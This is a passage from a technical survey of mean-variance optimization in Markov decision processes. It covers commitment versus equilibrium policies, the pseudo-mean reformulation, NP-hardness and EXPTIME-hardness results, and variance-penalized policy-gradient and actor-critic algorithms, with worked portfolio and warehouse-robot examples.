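Basak and Chabakauri (2010), in *Dynamic Mean-Variance Asset Allocation*, applied the equilibrium approach to investment and derived explicit formulas for the portfolios. Earlier work had found only commitment and myopic solutions. *Variance strikes back* (2025) places them among the first to apply this approach to mean-variance portfolios and lists about a dozen later papers that develop it. Björk and Murgoci (2014), in *A theory of Markovian time-inconsistent stochastic control in discrete time*, extended the theory to a general class of problems,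 replacing the single Bellman equation with a system of equations.

For an MDP with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, Sobel's recursion is enough to compute an equilibrium. The agent works backward, and at each state it chooses the action with the highest J(s) − βσ²(s), holding the later actions fixed. It has to store the mean and variance for each state and time because it needs both to evaluate earlier actions. It does not need to remember its accumulated reward, because that reward adds the same constant to the return whatever the agent does next.

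An equilibrium is harder to define in continuous time, where each self acts for only an instant and so has no effect on the outcome. Björk and colleagues therefore let a self deviate for a short period, divide the resulting change in score by the length of the period, and take the limit as the period shrinks to zero. They also warn that a problem may have several equilibria.

The main argument for commitment is that it gives the highest score by the original objective. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) shows that the loss from using an equilibrium plan grows with the horizon. A simple case makes the size of the loss clear. An investor divides money between cash that earns no interest and one risky asset, whose returns are independent from period to period. Let k be the square of the asset's mean return per period divided by its standard deviation. From a formula in Xia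 and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, the best committed plan over N periods improves on holding cash by

((1 + k)ᴺ − 1)/(4β).

The equilibrium investor puts the same amount into the asset every period and gains Nk/(4β) over N periods. This gain grows like simple interest at rate k, while the committed investor's gain grows like compound interest at the same rate. With k = 0.04, the committed investor gains 20% more than the equilibrium investor over 10 periods and about three times as much over 50.

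*Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (2023) compares the two kinds of plan for a single risky asset and finds that under the mean-variance criterion the equilibrium investor also takes less risk, though only slightly less when the horizon is short.

The case for an equilibrium plan is that people can often change their plans. A fund manager who intends to stop taking profitable risks after a good half-year may not stop when the time comes, and clients who know this should not value the fund as though the manager will. An equilibrium plan is one the manager can be expected to follow. A committed plan can also depend on an arbitrary starting date. If the manager's year had begun in July instead of January, the committed plan for August could be different, even though the market and the fund were the same.

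However, with a constant β, the amount an equilibrium investor puts into the risky asset does not depend on wealth, so a millionaire and someone with a thousand dollars would invest the same sum in it. Björk, Murgoci and Zhou (2011), in *Mean–Variance Portfolio Optimization with State Dependent Risk Aversion*, consider this unrealistic, so they let risk aversion vary with wealth.

Commitment is often the more natural choice for a machine, since a program can keep running the policy its designers installed. It also suits cases where the spread across episodes is what matters. For example, a manufacturer may want to deposit material evenly across many components. If one component has already received more than usual, the machine should deposit less from then on, even if the remaining deposit involves no uncertainty. An equilibrium policy would ignore the earlier excess.

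*Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* replaces the agent's current state with the probability distribution over all the states the agent could be in, as though a large population of agents had started together. The variance is then the spread of results across the population, so lucky and unlucky agents' results all still count at every later step. Backward induction works for this larger problem, and the resulting plan is time-consistent. But the planner has to consider every possible distribution over states, which Xia and Yu judge computationally intractable.

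### The target reformulation

A planner who accepts commitment can still use dynamic programming after some algebra. The troublesome part of the objective is the squared mean in

E[G] − β Var[G] = E[G] − βE[G²] + β(E[G])².

The identity

x² = max over y of (2xy − y²)

removes it. To see why the identity holds, note that 2xy − y² = x² − (x − y)², which is largest when y = x. Setting x = E[G] gives

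E[G] − β Var[G] = max over y of E[G − β(G − y)²].

Maximizing the right-hand side over both the policy and the number y, in either order, therefore gives the best policy. Xia and Yu call y the "pseudo mean" because it replaces the true mean in the variance formula.

For a fixed y, the agent maximizes the expected value of a quadratic utility, G − β(G − y)². This utility rises with G up to a peak at

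G = y + 1/(2β),

and falls beyond it. It also falls equally fast on both sides of the peak, so the agent is minimizing its expected squared distance from a target of y + 1/(2β).

In the two-stage example with β = 3, setting y = 1 puts the target at about 1.17. A total of 1 is closer to this target than a total of 0 or 2, so the agent takes the second reward if it has won 0 and declines it if it has won 1, which is the best committed plan.

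Dynamic programming can find such a policy if the accumulated reward, w, is part of the state. Without discounting, the equations for a task that ends at step T are

V_T(s, w) = w − β(w − y)²

Vₜ(s, w) = max over actions of E[Vₜ₊₁(S′, w + R)].

The agent receives the utility of its total reward at the end, and at every earlier step it maximizes the expected value of that utility. Because this is an ordinary expectation, improving a later value can never lower an earlier one, which restores monotonicity. Xia and Yu store y minus the accumulated reward instead of w, but the two carry the same information once y is known.

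Including the reward collected so far in the state makes the state space larger. The planner must compute a separate value for each total the agent might have collected by each step, and the number of possible totals can be very large. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that exponential utility avoids this problem. With exponential utility, past reward multiplies the utility of every future outcome by the same factor, so it does not affect the choice of action.

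The reformulation also shows why the warehouse robot's coin flip was never optimal under a variance penalty. For a fixed y, flipping a coin between two policies gives a score halfway between theirs, which cannot beat the better one. Xia and Yu prove that if policies can depend on past rewards, some deterministic policy is always optimal for the penalized objective.

Adding accumulated reward to the state is a general technique. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits Bäuerle and Ott (2011) and Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) with using it to optimize other functions of the return. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same structure, an outer search over a parameter and an inner problem that tracks accumulated cost, for a wider family of risk measures.

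A more direct approach, called distributional dynamic programming, works backward with the whole distribution of the return instead of its mean. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives examples of objectives other than expected utilities that this method can optimize when the number of steps is finite. It is still unknown whether the method can optimize any such objective in discounted tasks that never end.

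### Why alternating can stop at a local optimum

The planner still has to find the right y. For any given policy, the best y is that policy's mean return, so at the optimum y equals the mean return of the optimal policy. The planner can therefore start with some policy, set y to its mean return, find the best policy for that y, and repeat with the new policy until nothing changes. No step can lower the score, and an MDP with finitely many states, actions and steps has finitely many deterministic policies, so the procedure eventually stops.

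It may stop at the wrong policy, since each half of the procedure assumes that the other half is already right. A high y leads to a policy that aims for a high total, and the high mean of that policy then confirms the high y. This is what happens in the two-stage example with β = 3:

| Starting y | Best policy for that y | Mean of that policy | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/3 | Stop at once | 0 | 0 |
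| Between 1/3 and 4/3 | Gamble, then take the second reward only after a 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 4/3 | Gamble, then always take the second reward | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Each policy's mean lies in the range of y for which that policy is best, so the procedure stops after one round wherever it starts. It finds the best policy only if it starts in the middle range. To get from y = 1.5 to y = 1, the planner would have to pass through values near 4/3, where the best achievable score is only 0.67. Changing only y or only the policy lowers the score.

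The same pattern holds in general. For any one policy, the score as a function of y is a downward-opening parabola that peaks at the policy's mean. The best score at each y is the highest value among these parabolas, and the resulting curve can have several peaks. Xia and Yu prove that their version of the alternating procedure always reaches one of these peaks, but not necessarily the highest.

A planner could instead try many values of y across the range of possible totals and keep the best result. Because y is a single number, a fine enough grid will get close to the global optimum, but the planner must solve the enlarged MDP again for each value. Restarting the alternating procedure from several values of y takes less computation but doesn't guarantee a result near the global optimum.

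Xia and Yu show that a problem has only one local optimum when its states and actions are continuous and form convex sets, and the next state and the reward are both linear in the current state and action. In their experiments, the procedure always found the global optimum for a portfolio problem, which meets these conditions, and for a queueing problem. In an inventory problem, it found only local optima.

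### The embedding in portfolio choice

The portfolio problem is where this approach began. Li and Ng (2000), in *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, gave the first explicit solution to the mean-variance problem over several periods, almost fifty years after Markowitz solved it for one. As *A Geometric Approach to Multiperiod Mean Variance Optimization* explains, they embedded the problem in one that involves only the mean and the second moment of final wealth. The target reformulation does the same thing. Expanding the quadratic utility gives

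G − β(G − y)² = (1 + 2βy)G − βG² − βy²,

so for a fixed y the agent trades off E[G] against E[G²], with 1 + 2βy as the weight on the mean. Dynamic programming can handle both quantities because they are plain expectations.

Xia and Yu checked their method against an example from Li and Ng, in which an investor with initial wealth 1 divides it among three risky assets and a riskless one over four periods, with β = 2. They started the alternating procedure from y = 2, 5, 10, 12 and 20, and it converged to about 10.1 each time, matching the exact solution. Xia and Yu's general formula for the optimal policy is also identical to Li and Ng's. The investor in this example does not need to track accumulated reward separately, because current wealth already includes it.

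The formula also shows how a committed investor behaves. With one risky asset and cash that earns no interest, the amount to invest in each period is

μ/(μ² + σ²) × (target − current wealth),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the asset's return per period, and the target is y + 1/(2β), with y now the mean of final wealth. The investor takes large risks when far below the target and smaller ones when close to it. If a very good period carries wealth past the target, the amount becomes negative: the investor bets against an asset that is expected to rise, and so pays, on average, to bring wealth back down.

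## How hard exact mean-variance planning is

The alternating procedure can stop at the wrong policy, and searching over many values of y takes a lot of computation. Results from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require, show that an exact method that is always fast cannot exist for some versions of mean-variance planning and is very unlikely to exist for others.

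### What counts as fast

Complexity theorists measure the size of a problem by how many digits it takes to write down, which for an MDP includes the states, actions, rewards and probabilities. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, such as its cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

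A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. The usual proof is a reduction, which translates a known NP-hard problem into the new one in polynomial time.

Some NP-hard problems are difficult only when they contain large numbers. A polynomial-time algorithm's running time can grow only polynomially with the length of the input, and a reward of 1,000,000 adds just seven digits to that length. A pseudopolynomial algorithm's running time can also grow with the reward's value, which is acceptable when the rewards are small whole numbers. A strongly NP-hard problem is still NP-hard even when all its numbers are small, so it has no pseudopolynomial algorithm unless P = NP.

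### Six classes of policy

Mannor and Tsitsiklis ask whether an MDP with a fixed number of steps and no discounting has a policy with mean at least m and variance at most c. The answer depends on which of six classes of policy is allowed. A policy can use the time and current state, those two plus the accumulated reward, or the full history, and in each case it can be deterministic or randomized.

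Randomization can help even with only one decision. In the earlier choice between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble with mean 1 and variance 1, an agent that gambles with probability p has mean reward p and variance 2p − p². Under a variance limit of 0.5, it can raise p to about 0.29.

The decision problem is NP-hard for all six classes. For the two classes that ignore accumulated reward, it is strongly NP-hard.

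### Zero variance and splitting numbers

The main proof uses the Subset Sum problem, which is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, (3, 1, 2) can be split this way because 3 = 1 + 2, but (3, 1, 1) can't because its sum is odd.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis turn any such list of numbers into an MDP. The episode starts with a fair coin flip. After heads, it ends with a total reward of 0. After tails, the agent passes through one state for each number, and in each state it chooses whether to add that number to its total or subtract it. The question is whether any policy has zero variance. Since heads always gives 0, such a policy must also bring the total after tails to 0.

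For (3, 1, 2), the agent can add 3, then subtract 1 and 2. Its total is 0 after either flip, so the variance is zero. For (3, 1, 1), the possible totals after tails are ±1, ±3 and ±5. The lowest possible variance is 0.25, which the agent gets with a total of 1 or −1. A planner that could always determine whether zero variance is possible could therefore solve Subset Sum.

This MDP contains only one random event, so the difficulty comes from the number of combinations. A list of 200 numbers can be added and subtracted in 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways. If no number exceeds 1,000, every total lies between −200,000 and 200,000, and a program can go through the list one number at a time, recording which totals are reachable so far. If the numbers have a hundred digits each, nearly every combination can give a different total, and this record becomes far too long. The reduction therefore does not rule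 out pseudopolynomial algorithms.

The penalized problem is also NP-hard, as the same MDP shows. If the total after tails is x, the mean is x/2 and the variance is x²/4, so the score is x/2 − βx²/4. With β = 3, this is 0 when x = 0 and negative for every other whole number. Randomizing cannot raise the best score, so the best score is 0 if the list has an equal split and negative otherwise.

The target reformulation has the same problem. With β = 3 and y = 0, the agent maximizes x/2 − 3x²/2, which is again 0 when x = 0 and negative for every other whole number. Finding the best policy is therefore NP-hard even for a single fixed value of y.

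### Policies that ignore accumulated reward

Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that the problem remains NP-hard when policies can use only the time and the current state, even if every reward is −1, 0 or 1.

Their proof uses 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. The problem is to decide whether each variable in a set can be made true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause has three alternatives, such as "x₂ or not x₄ or x₅".

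In the corresponding MDP, the first step either ends the episode with a total of 0 or takes the agent to a state for one of the clauses, all with equal probability. The agent then picks one of the clause's three alternatives, receiving 1 for a plain variable, such as x₂, or −1 for a negated one, such as "not x₄". It moves to the state for that variable, which is the same for every clause that contains the variable. There it chooses a reward of −1, which stands for making the variable true, or 1, for making it false.

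Zero variance again requires every episode to total 0. If the agent picks x₂ in one clause, it receives 1 and must then choose −1 in the state for x₂. If it picks "not x₂" in another clause, it receives −1 and must then choose 1 in that same state. A policy that uses only the time and the state cannot do both reliably, so a zero-variance policy has to treat each variable consistently. Its choices therefore give truth values that satisfy every clause, and any truth values that satisfy every clause give a zero-variance policy.

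This MDP is hard only because the policy cannot depend on accumulated reward. An agent that remembered its accumulated reward could simply choose the reward that cancels the first one. Since policies without this information can also perform worse, Mannor and Tsitsiklis see no reason to consider them further in exact planning. Reinforcement learning agents often use them anyway because they are simpler to represent, but that does not make the best one easier to find.

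### Linear programming on the enlarged state

If policies can randomize and depend on accumulated reward, pseudopolynomial algorithms can answer some of these questions exactly. These algorithms use the enlarged state (s, w), where w is the accumulated reward. The policy's state-action frequency zₜ(s, w, a) is the probability that, at step t, the agent is in state s with accumulated reward w and takes action a.

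The frequencies satisfy linear constraints. They are nonnegative, they add up to 1 at each step, and the probability of reaching an enlarged state is the sum of the frequencies at the previous step, each multiplied by the chance of moving to that state. Any set of numbers that satisfies these constraints corresponds to a policy. The policy's probability of choosing an action in an enlarged state is the frequency of that action in that state divided by the total frequency of the state.

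Let z_T(s, w) be the probability of finishing in state s with total reward w. Then

E[G] = Σ w z_T(s, w) and E[G²] = Σ w² z_T(s, w).

E[G] and E[G²] are both linear in the frequencies. To check whether some policy has mean exactly m and variance exactly c, the planner adds two equations, E[G] = m and E[G²] = c + m². The result is a linear program, a problem with only linear equations and inequalities, which standard algorithms solve in time polynomial in its size.

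The number of enlarged states depends on the rewards. If the rewards are whole numbers between −K and K and the task lasts T steps, there are at most 2KT + 1 reward totals for each state. With 100 states, 50 steps and K = 10, this gives up to about 100,000 enlarged states. If the planner records the same rewards in hundredths of a unit, there can be about 10 million.

The linear program can also handle a mean of exactly m with a variance of at most c. The original question is harder because it allows any mean of m or more. The variance limit is then E[G²] − (E[G])² ≤ c with E[G] unknown, and the squared term is not linear. The warehouse robot shows the effect of this term:

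| Policy | Mean | Second moment | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Aisle | 6 | 52 | 16 |
| Fair coin flip between them | 5.5 | 38.5 | 8.25 |

The coin flip's mean and second moment both lie exactly halfway between those of the two routes. Its variance is 8.25 instead of 8. In general, if an agent follows one policy with probability p and another otherwise, its variance is

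p Var₁ + (1 − p) Var₂ + p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂)²,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two policies. Without the last term, mixing policies would fill in the straight line between their mean-variance pairs. The set of reachable pairs of mean and second moment is therefore always a convex polygon, while the set of reachable pairs of mean and variance need not be convex.

Because of this, Mannor and Tsitsiklis found no exact pseudopolynomial algorithm for their original question, or even for finding the smallest possible variance, and they left open whether one exists. They did find one for deciding whether zero variance is possible. Zero variance requires the agent to guarantee some particular total, as if an opponent chose the outcome of every random event. A planner can solve this game backward from the last step for each possible total.

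### Approximating the trade-off

When an exact answer takes too much computation, a planner can approximate the trade-off curve between mean and variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis divide the range of possible means into narrow intervals. For each interval, they use a linear program to find the smallest second moment of any policy whose mean lies inside it. Subtracting the square of the interval's upper end gives an estimate of the smallest variance in that interval. The estimated smallest variance for a mean of at least m is the lowest of these estimates over the interval containing m and all higher intervals.

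Let v*(m) be the true smallest variance among policies with mean at least m, and let v̂(m) be the estimate. For any positive tolerances ε and ν that the user chooses, the algorithm guarantees that

v*(m − ν) − ε ≤ v̂(m) ≤ v*(m + ν) + ε.

With m = 100, ν = 1 and ε = 2, for example, the estimate is at most 2 below the smallest variance for a mean of 99, and at most 2 above the smallest variance for a mean of 101. This guarantee is tight where the smallest variance changes little with the mean, but the estimate for 100 can be far off if the smallest variance rises steeply between 99 and 101. Mannor and Tsitsiklis did not know of an efficient algorithm that always comes within ε of v*(m) itself.

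The running time is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, and in K, 1/ε and 1/ν, but it can still be long. With K = 10, 20 steps and both tolerances set to 3, the intervals in the proof are 0.005 wide, so the planner has to solve about 80,000 linear programs.

The algorithm also works for rewards that are not whole numbers, if the planner first rounds them down to multiples of a small unit. The rounding changes a return over T steps by at most T units. Another version works backward from the last step and stores, for each enlarged state, the polygon of means and second moments that the agent can still reach. The planner simplifies the polygons as it goes to limit the number of corners. Mannor and Tsitsiklis expect this version to be faster in practice.

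### The penalized problem without a fixed horizon

Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, study the objective E[G] − β Var[G] in tasks with no step limit that end when the agent reaches a goal. They assume that every reward is a nonnegative whole number, that the highest possible mean is finite and that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1. Their results also hold when every reward is zero or negative. The threshold problem is to decide whether the best value of this objective is at least a given number.

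They prove that this problem is EXPTIME-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class EXPTIME. These are the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, or at most 2 to the power of a polynomial in the problem's size. The threshold problem also lies in NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a proof of a "yes" answer can be checked in exponential time. Its exact difficulty between these two bounds remains open.

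The proof builds on the problem of deciding whether an agent can guarantee a total reward of exactly k, which Haase and Kiefer had shown to be EXPTIME-hard in 2015. Much as in the Subset Sum proof, Piribauer and colleagues add a fair coin flip at the start, which either ends the episode with a total of k or starts the original task. If β is large enough, the agent can score k or more only by making the variance zero, which requires a guaranteed total of k in the original task.

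The coin flip is the only random event in the Subset Sum MDP, but here every step can be random, so the agent needs a plan for each total it might have reached in each state. Loops can also make the totals very large. Even without loops, the threshold problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including all problems in NP.

NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time exact algorithms only if P differs from NP. OpenAI's October 2026 refutation of the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis leaves that conjecture intact, because the new 3-SAT algorithm is still far from polynomial and, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives nothing new for Subset Sum. EXPTIME-hardness rules out polynomial-time exact algorithms unconditionally, because some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

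### When to stop collecting reward

An algorithm can solve the threshold problem because the agent does not need to remember arbitrarily large totals. Piribauer and colleagues prove that every such task has a saturation point. Once the accumulated reward reaches it, the best policy minimizes the expected further reward, because the total is so far above the mean that more reward adds more to the variance penalty than to the mean.

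In one of their examples, an agent collects 1 each time a fair coin lands heads, until the first tails. It can then take or decline one more unit. These are the results with β = 1:

| Policy for the last unit | Mean | Variance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always decline | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Always take | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Take only if the total is below 2 | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.56 |

The last policy is the best one. It turns down a free unit in a quarter of all episodes.

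A planner can therefore track totals up to the saturation point and use one fixed rule beyond it, which makes the enlarged MDP finite but possibly enormous. The formula in the proof puts the saturation point at nW/qⁿ or higher, where n is the number of states, W is the largest reward and q is the smallest transition probability. With ten states, W = 1 and q = 0.1, that is at least 10¹¹. The formula is also very conservative. In the coin example, it gives a saturation point above 1,000, although the best policy stops taking reward at 2. A planner that could find a tighter saturation point for a particular task would have a much smaller problem to solve.

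The argument fails if rewards can be both positive and negative, because a saturation point may not exist. For some related objectives, allowing both signs makes the problem at least as hard as a number theory question that had been open for decades when Piribauer and colleagues wrote their paper. They left open whether this also holds for the variance penalty.

### Using variance only to break ties

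The problem becomes much easier if the agent maximizes the mean first and uses variance only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum. Piribauer and colleagues show how to find the policy with the lowest variance among these in polynomial time. Their result allows integer rewards, including negative ones, as long as the highest mean is finite.

The planner first computes the highest mean J(s) from every state, as in an ordinary MDP. It then deletes every action that does not achieve that mean. All the remaining policies have the same means, so the choice among them cannot change the values J(s) in the variance recursion. Each step adds an expected

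E[(R + J(S′) − J(s))²]

to the variance, and this amount now depends only on the current state and action. Minimizing the variance becomes an ordinary problem of minimizing an expected total cost. The resulting policy is deterministic and uses only the current state.

Monotonicity holds again when the means are fixed, but this helps only when several policies tie for the highest mean. For the warehouse robot, the planner would delete the corridor and choose the aisle, which has a variance of 16. A user willing to give up even a little average reward for a steadier result still faces the hard problem.

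### Settling for a local optimum

These results help explain why Xia and Yu's alternating procedure guarantees only a local optimum for a general MDP with a fixed number of steps. If two policies with different means tie at the current value of y, the procedure switches to the other policy when that improves the score, so it does not get stuck where two parabolas cross.

Each round requires a full backward pass over the enlarged state. In Xia and Yu's inventory problem, the stock ranges from 0 to 10 and the return over ten periods lies between −300 and 400, so there are at most 7,711 enlarged states (11 stock levels times 701 totals). A computer can handle this easily, but the number of enlarged states can grow exponentially with the number of steps if the rewards are not small whole numbers. Xia and Yu observed that the procedure usually needs only a few rounds, but they give no worst-case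 limit on the number of rounds.

Xia and Yu compared the procedure with a search over about 7,000 values of y in the inventory problem. When the initial stock was between 0 and 4, the procedure found the global optimum from all five starting values of y. With more initial stock, it sometimes stopped at a different local optimum, although starting from y = 500 always led to the global one. The local optima had similar scores, which they take as a hint that a local optimum is often good enough in practice. One small inventory problem is limited evidence for this, and in the two-stage example with β = 3, a bad starting value leads to a score of 0 when the best possible score is 1.

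A global optimum is easier to guarantee for a different objective, which penalizes the long-run variance of individual rewards. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an algorithm that finds the global optimum of this objective in finitely many iterations.

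## Policy-gradient and actor-critic algorithms for return variance

The hardness results apply to finding the best policy overall. Most learning algorithms in the field aim only to improve one policy until no small change helps, and Prashanth and Fu cite the hardness results as the reason for this narrower aim. A policy-gradient algorithm describes the policy by adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. It estimates from experience how the objective changes with θ, then moves θ a small step in the direction of improvement. It needs no model of the environment and no separate plan for every total reward the agent might have collected, but it may find only a locally best policy.

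### The gradient of the variance

Suppose the policy takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), which changes smoothly with θ. The probability of a whole episode is a product of these action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Let z be the gradient of the logarithm of that product with respect to θ. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ:

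z = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

The agent can therefore compute z without knowing how the environment works. The mean return J is the sum over all episodes of probability times return. Since the gradient of a probability p equals p ∇ log p,

∇J = E[Gz] and ∇M = E[G²z],

where M is again the second moment, E[G²]. This is the likelihood-ratio method. The variance is M − J², so its gradient is

∇Var[G] = ∇M − 2J∇J = E[G²z] − 2J E[Gz].

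To work through one update, let the warehouse robot choose the aisle with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). For this policy, z is 1 − p after a trip down the aisle and −p after a trip down the corridor. The robot starts at θ = 0, where p = 0.5, and makes four trips:

| Trip | G | z | Gz | G²z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −12.5 |
| Corridor | 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −12.5 |
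| Clear aisle | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Blocked aisle | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 5.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 6.75 |

Suppose separate trips under the same policy have given an estimate of 5.5 for J. The estimated gradient of the variance is 6.75 − 2 × 5.5 × 0.25 = 4. With β = 0.05, the gradient of the penalized objective is 0.25 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.05, so a step size of 1 raises θ to 0.05 and the probability of the aisle to about 0.51. With β = 0.1 instead, the gradient is −0.15 and the probability falls to about 0.46. Both moves are in the right direction, because the aisle has the higher score only when β is below 0.0625. The estimates are exact here because these four trips happen to match the true odds, but most batches would give estimates that are too high or too low.

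### Double sampling

The robot needs separate trips because J∇J is a product of two expectations. A single trip gives G as an estimate of J and Gz as an estimate of ∇J, but both depend on the same random outcome, so their product, G²z, averages ∇M instead of J∇J. If the robot used one trip for everything, its estimate of the variance gradient would be G²z − 2G²z = −G²z, which averages −6.75 when the correct value is 4. Because the sign is wrong, updates meant to lower the variance would raise it.

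Estimating both factors from the same batch reduces this bias but does not remove it. With batches of four trips, the estimate averages about 1.3, a third of the correct value. Tamar and colleagues compare the difficulty to estimating the variance of a random variable from a single sample.

Double sampling solves the problem by estimating the two factors from independent experience. In episodic tasks, two complete episodes under the same policy are enough, although *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2018) states that double sampling requires a simulator that can draw two next states for each state and action. With a larger batch, the agent can multiply each episode's Gz by the average return of the other episodes. The agent must hold its policy fixed for at least two episodes per update, and much of the work on these algorithms aims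 to avoid this.

### Fast estimates and a slow policy

Tamar and colleagues carry an estimate of the mean over from earlier episodes. After each episode, the agent makes three updates:

Ĵ ← Ĵ + α(G − Ĵ)

V̂ ← V̂ + α(G² − Ĵ² − V̂)

θ ← θ + η[G − β(G² − 2ĴG)]z.

V̂ is the estimated variance, and α and η are step sizes. The policy update uses the value of Ĵ from before the episode, so the randomness of the current episode does not enter both factors. But the earlier episodes came from slightly different policies, which makes Ĵ out of date. A two-timescale algorithm addresses this by letting η shrink faster than α, so that the policy changes slowly enough for the estimates to track it. For example, with α = 1/k^0.6 and η = 1/k at episode k, η is about 40 times smaller than α after 10,000 episodes.

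The coefficient β in this update is not constant. Tamar and colleagues start from a variance limit c and subtract λ(Var[G] − c)² from the mean whenever the variance exceeds the limit. The effective risk coefficient is therefore

β = 2λ max(0, V̂ − c),

which is zero while the policy respects the limit. Raising λ brings the solution closer to that of the original constrained problem. This form of penalty can reach policies that no constant β can. With the limit of 8.25 from the first section and λ = 1, the robot's penalized objective has a single peak, at a nearly fair coin flip between the routes with a variance of about 8.28.

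The last term of the policy update printed in the paper is 2Ĵ instead of 2ĴG. This appears to be a misprint, since the factor G is present in both the paper's gradient lemma and its update for the Sharpe ratio. Without G, the term contributes 2Ĵz, which has no effect on average because the probabilities of all episodes always add up to 1 and z therefore averages to zero. The agent would then penalize the second moment instead of the variance, and the second moment is large whenever returns are large, even if they are steady. For the robot with β = 0.05, the gradient would be 0.25 − 0.05 × 6.75 ≈ −0.09, which points toward the corridor although the aisle is better.

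Tamar and colleagues prove that the gradient of the penalized objective converges to zero with probability 1. They assume that every policy keeps returning to the starting state, that means and variances stay bounded, and that the objective is smooth with at most countably many local optima. Each sequence of step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, and η/α must go to zero. If the transition probabilities are known, the agent can differentiate the linear equations for J and σ² directly instead of sampling.

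Their experiment was a simple portfolio problem. An investor holds a liquid asset with a fixed interest rate and can move a fixed fraction of the available cash into an illiquid one. The illiquid asset pays a rate that switches at random between a high and a low value, locks up the money for several periods, and sometimes defaults. The reward is the logarithm of the investment return, so that rewards add up over time. The policy that maximized only the mean earned the most but was risky. A policy trained with a variance limit of 20 earned less but was less risky. The policy that maximized the Sharpe ratio almost never bought the illiquid asset.

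The policy was this cautious even though Tamar and colleagues had forced it to keep some randomness so that the variance could not fall to zero. They suggest that other risk measures may be more prudent than the Sharpe ratio.

### Critics for the mean and the second moment

In the updates above, the agent multiplies the return of the whole episode by z, so actions also get credit for rewards that came before them, which adds noise. An actor-critic algorithm removes some of this noise. The critic learns to predict the rewards that follow each action, and the actor (the policy) uses those predictions in its updates.

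Let J(s, a) and M(s, a) be the mean and second moment of the return after action a in state s, and let zₜ be the part of z that comes from step t. The usual policy gradient is ∇J = E[Σₜ zₜ J(sₜ, aₜ)]. Tamar and Mannor (2013), in *Variance Adjusted Actor Critic Algorithms*, derive the corresponding formula for the second moment. Without discounting, we can split the return at step t into the accumulated reward w and the further reward F. Then

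G² = w² + 2wF + F².

The action at step t cannot change w², so that term drops out. The averages of F and F² after the action are J(sₜ, aₜ) and M(sₜ, aₜ). Subtracting 2J(s₀)∇J, where s₀ is the starting state, gives

∇Var[G] = E[Σₜ zₜ (M(sₜ, aₜ) + 2(w − J(s₀)) J(sₜ, aₜ))].

The accumulated reward enters the gradient even if the policy itself cannot observe it.

Critics that approximate J and M with a few features make errors that would normally bias the gradient. Tamar and Mannor avoid this bias by using compatible features, which can reproduce every component of ∇ log π(a|s). A least-squares fit leaves errors that are uncorrelated with its features, and the gradient depends on the critics only through their products with zₜ, so the errors cancel. The term containing w needs a separate fit of J, with each observation weighted by w. The agent therefore trains two critics for the mean and one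 for the second moment, and keeps a running estimate of J(s₀).

If the critics learn faster than the policy changes, one episode per update is enough for the gradient of the true objective E[G] − β Var[G] to converge to zero with probability 1. But the proof requires the average accumulated reward to be positive wherever it is used as a weight. Tamar and Mannor suggest ensuring this by adding a constant to the reward, but that is harmless only when all episodes have the same length. If the robot received an extra 2 per minute, slow trips would earn more than fast ones, and the corridor would have a higher mean (19) than the aisle (18).

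The policy update printed in the paper also does not match the paper's own gradient formula. The signs of the two terms containing J are reversed, and the factor w is missing. The convergence proof uses the correct gradient, so an implementation should follow the formula above.

### Perturbing the policy and adapting the penalty

Discounting makes the gradient harder to estimate. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, show that ∇J weights a state visited at step t by γᵗ, while ∇M weights it by γ²ᵗ. ∇M also includes the gradient of the mean return from every state, not only the starting state.

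They avoid the formula by measuring the slope directly. The agent adds a small number d to some parameters and subtracts it from the others, deciding each sign Δᵢ = ±1 by a coin flip. It then simulates both the original and the perturbed policy. Critics estimate the mean and second moment from the starting state for each, giving Ĵ and M̂ for the original and Ĵ⁺ and M̂⁺ for the perturbed one. The updates are

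θᵢ ← θᵢ + (η/(dΔᵢ)) [(1 + 2βĴ)(Ĵ⁺ − Ĵ) − β(M̂⁺ − M̂)]

β ← β + ζ(M̂ − Ĵ² − c),

where ζ is a still smaller step size and the agent keeps β between zero and some maximum. The second update makes the usual adjustment of β automatically, so the user sets only the limit c.

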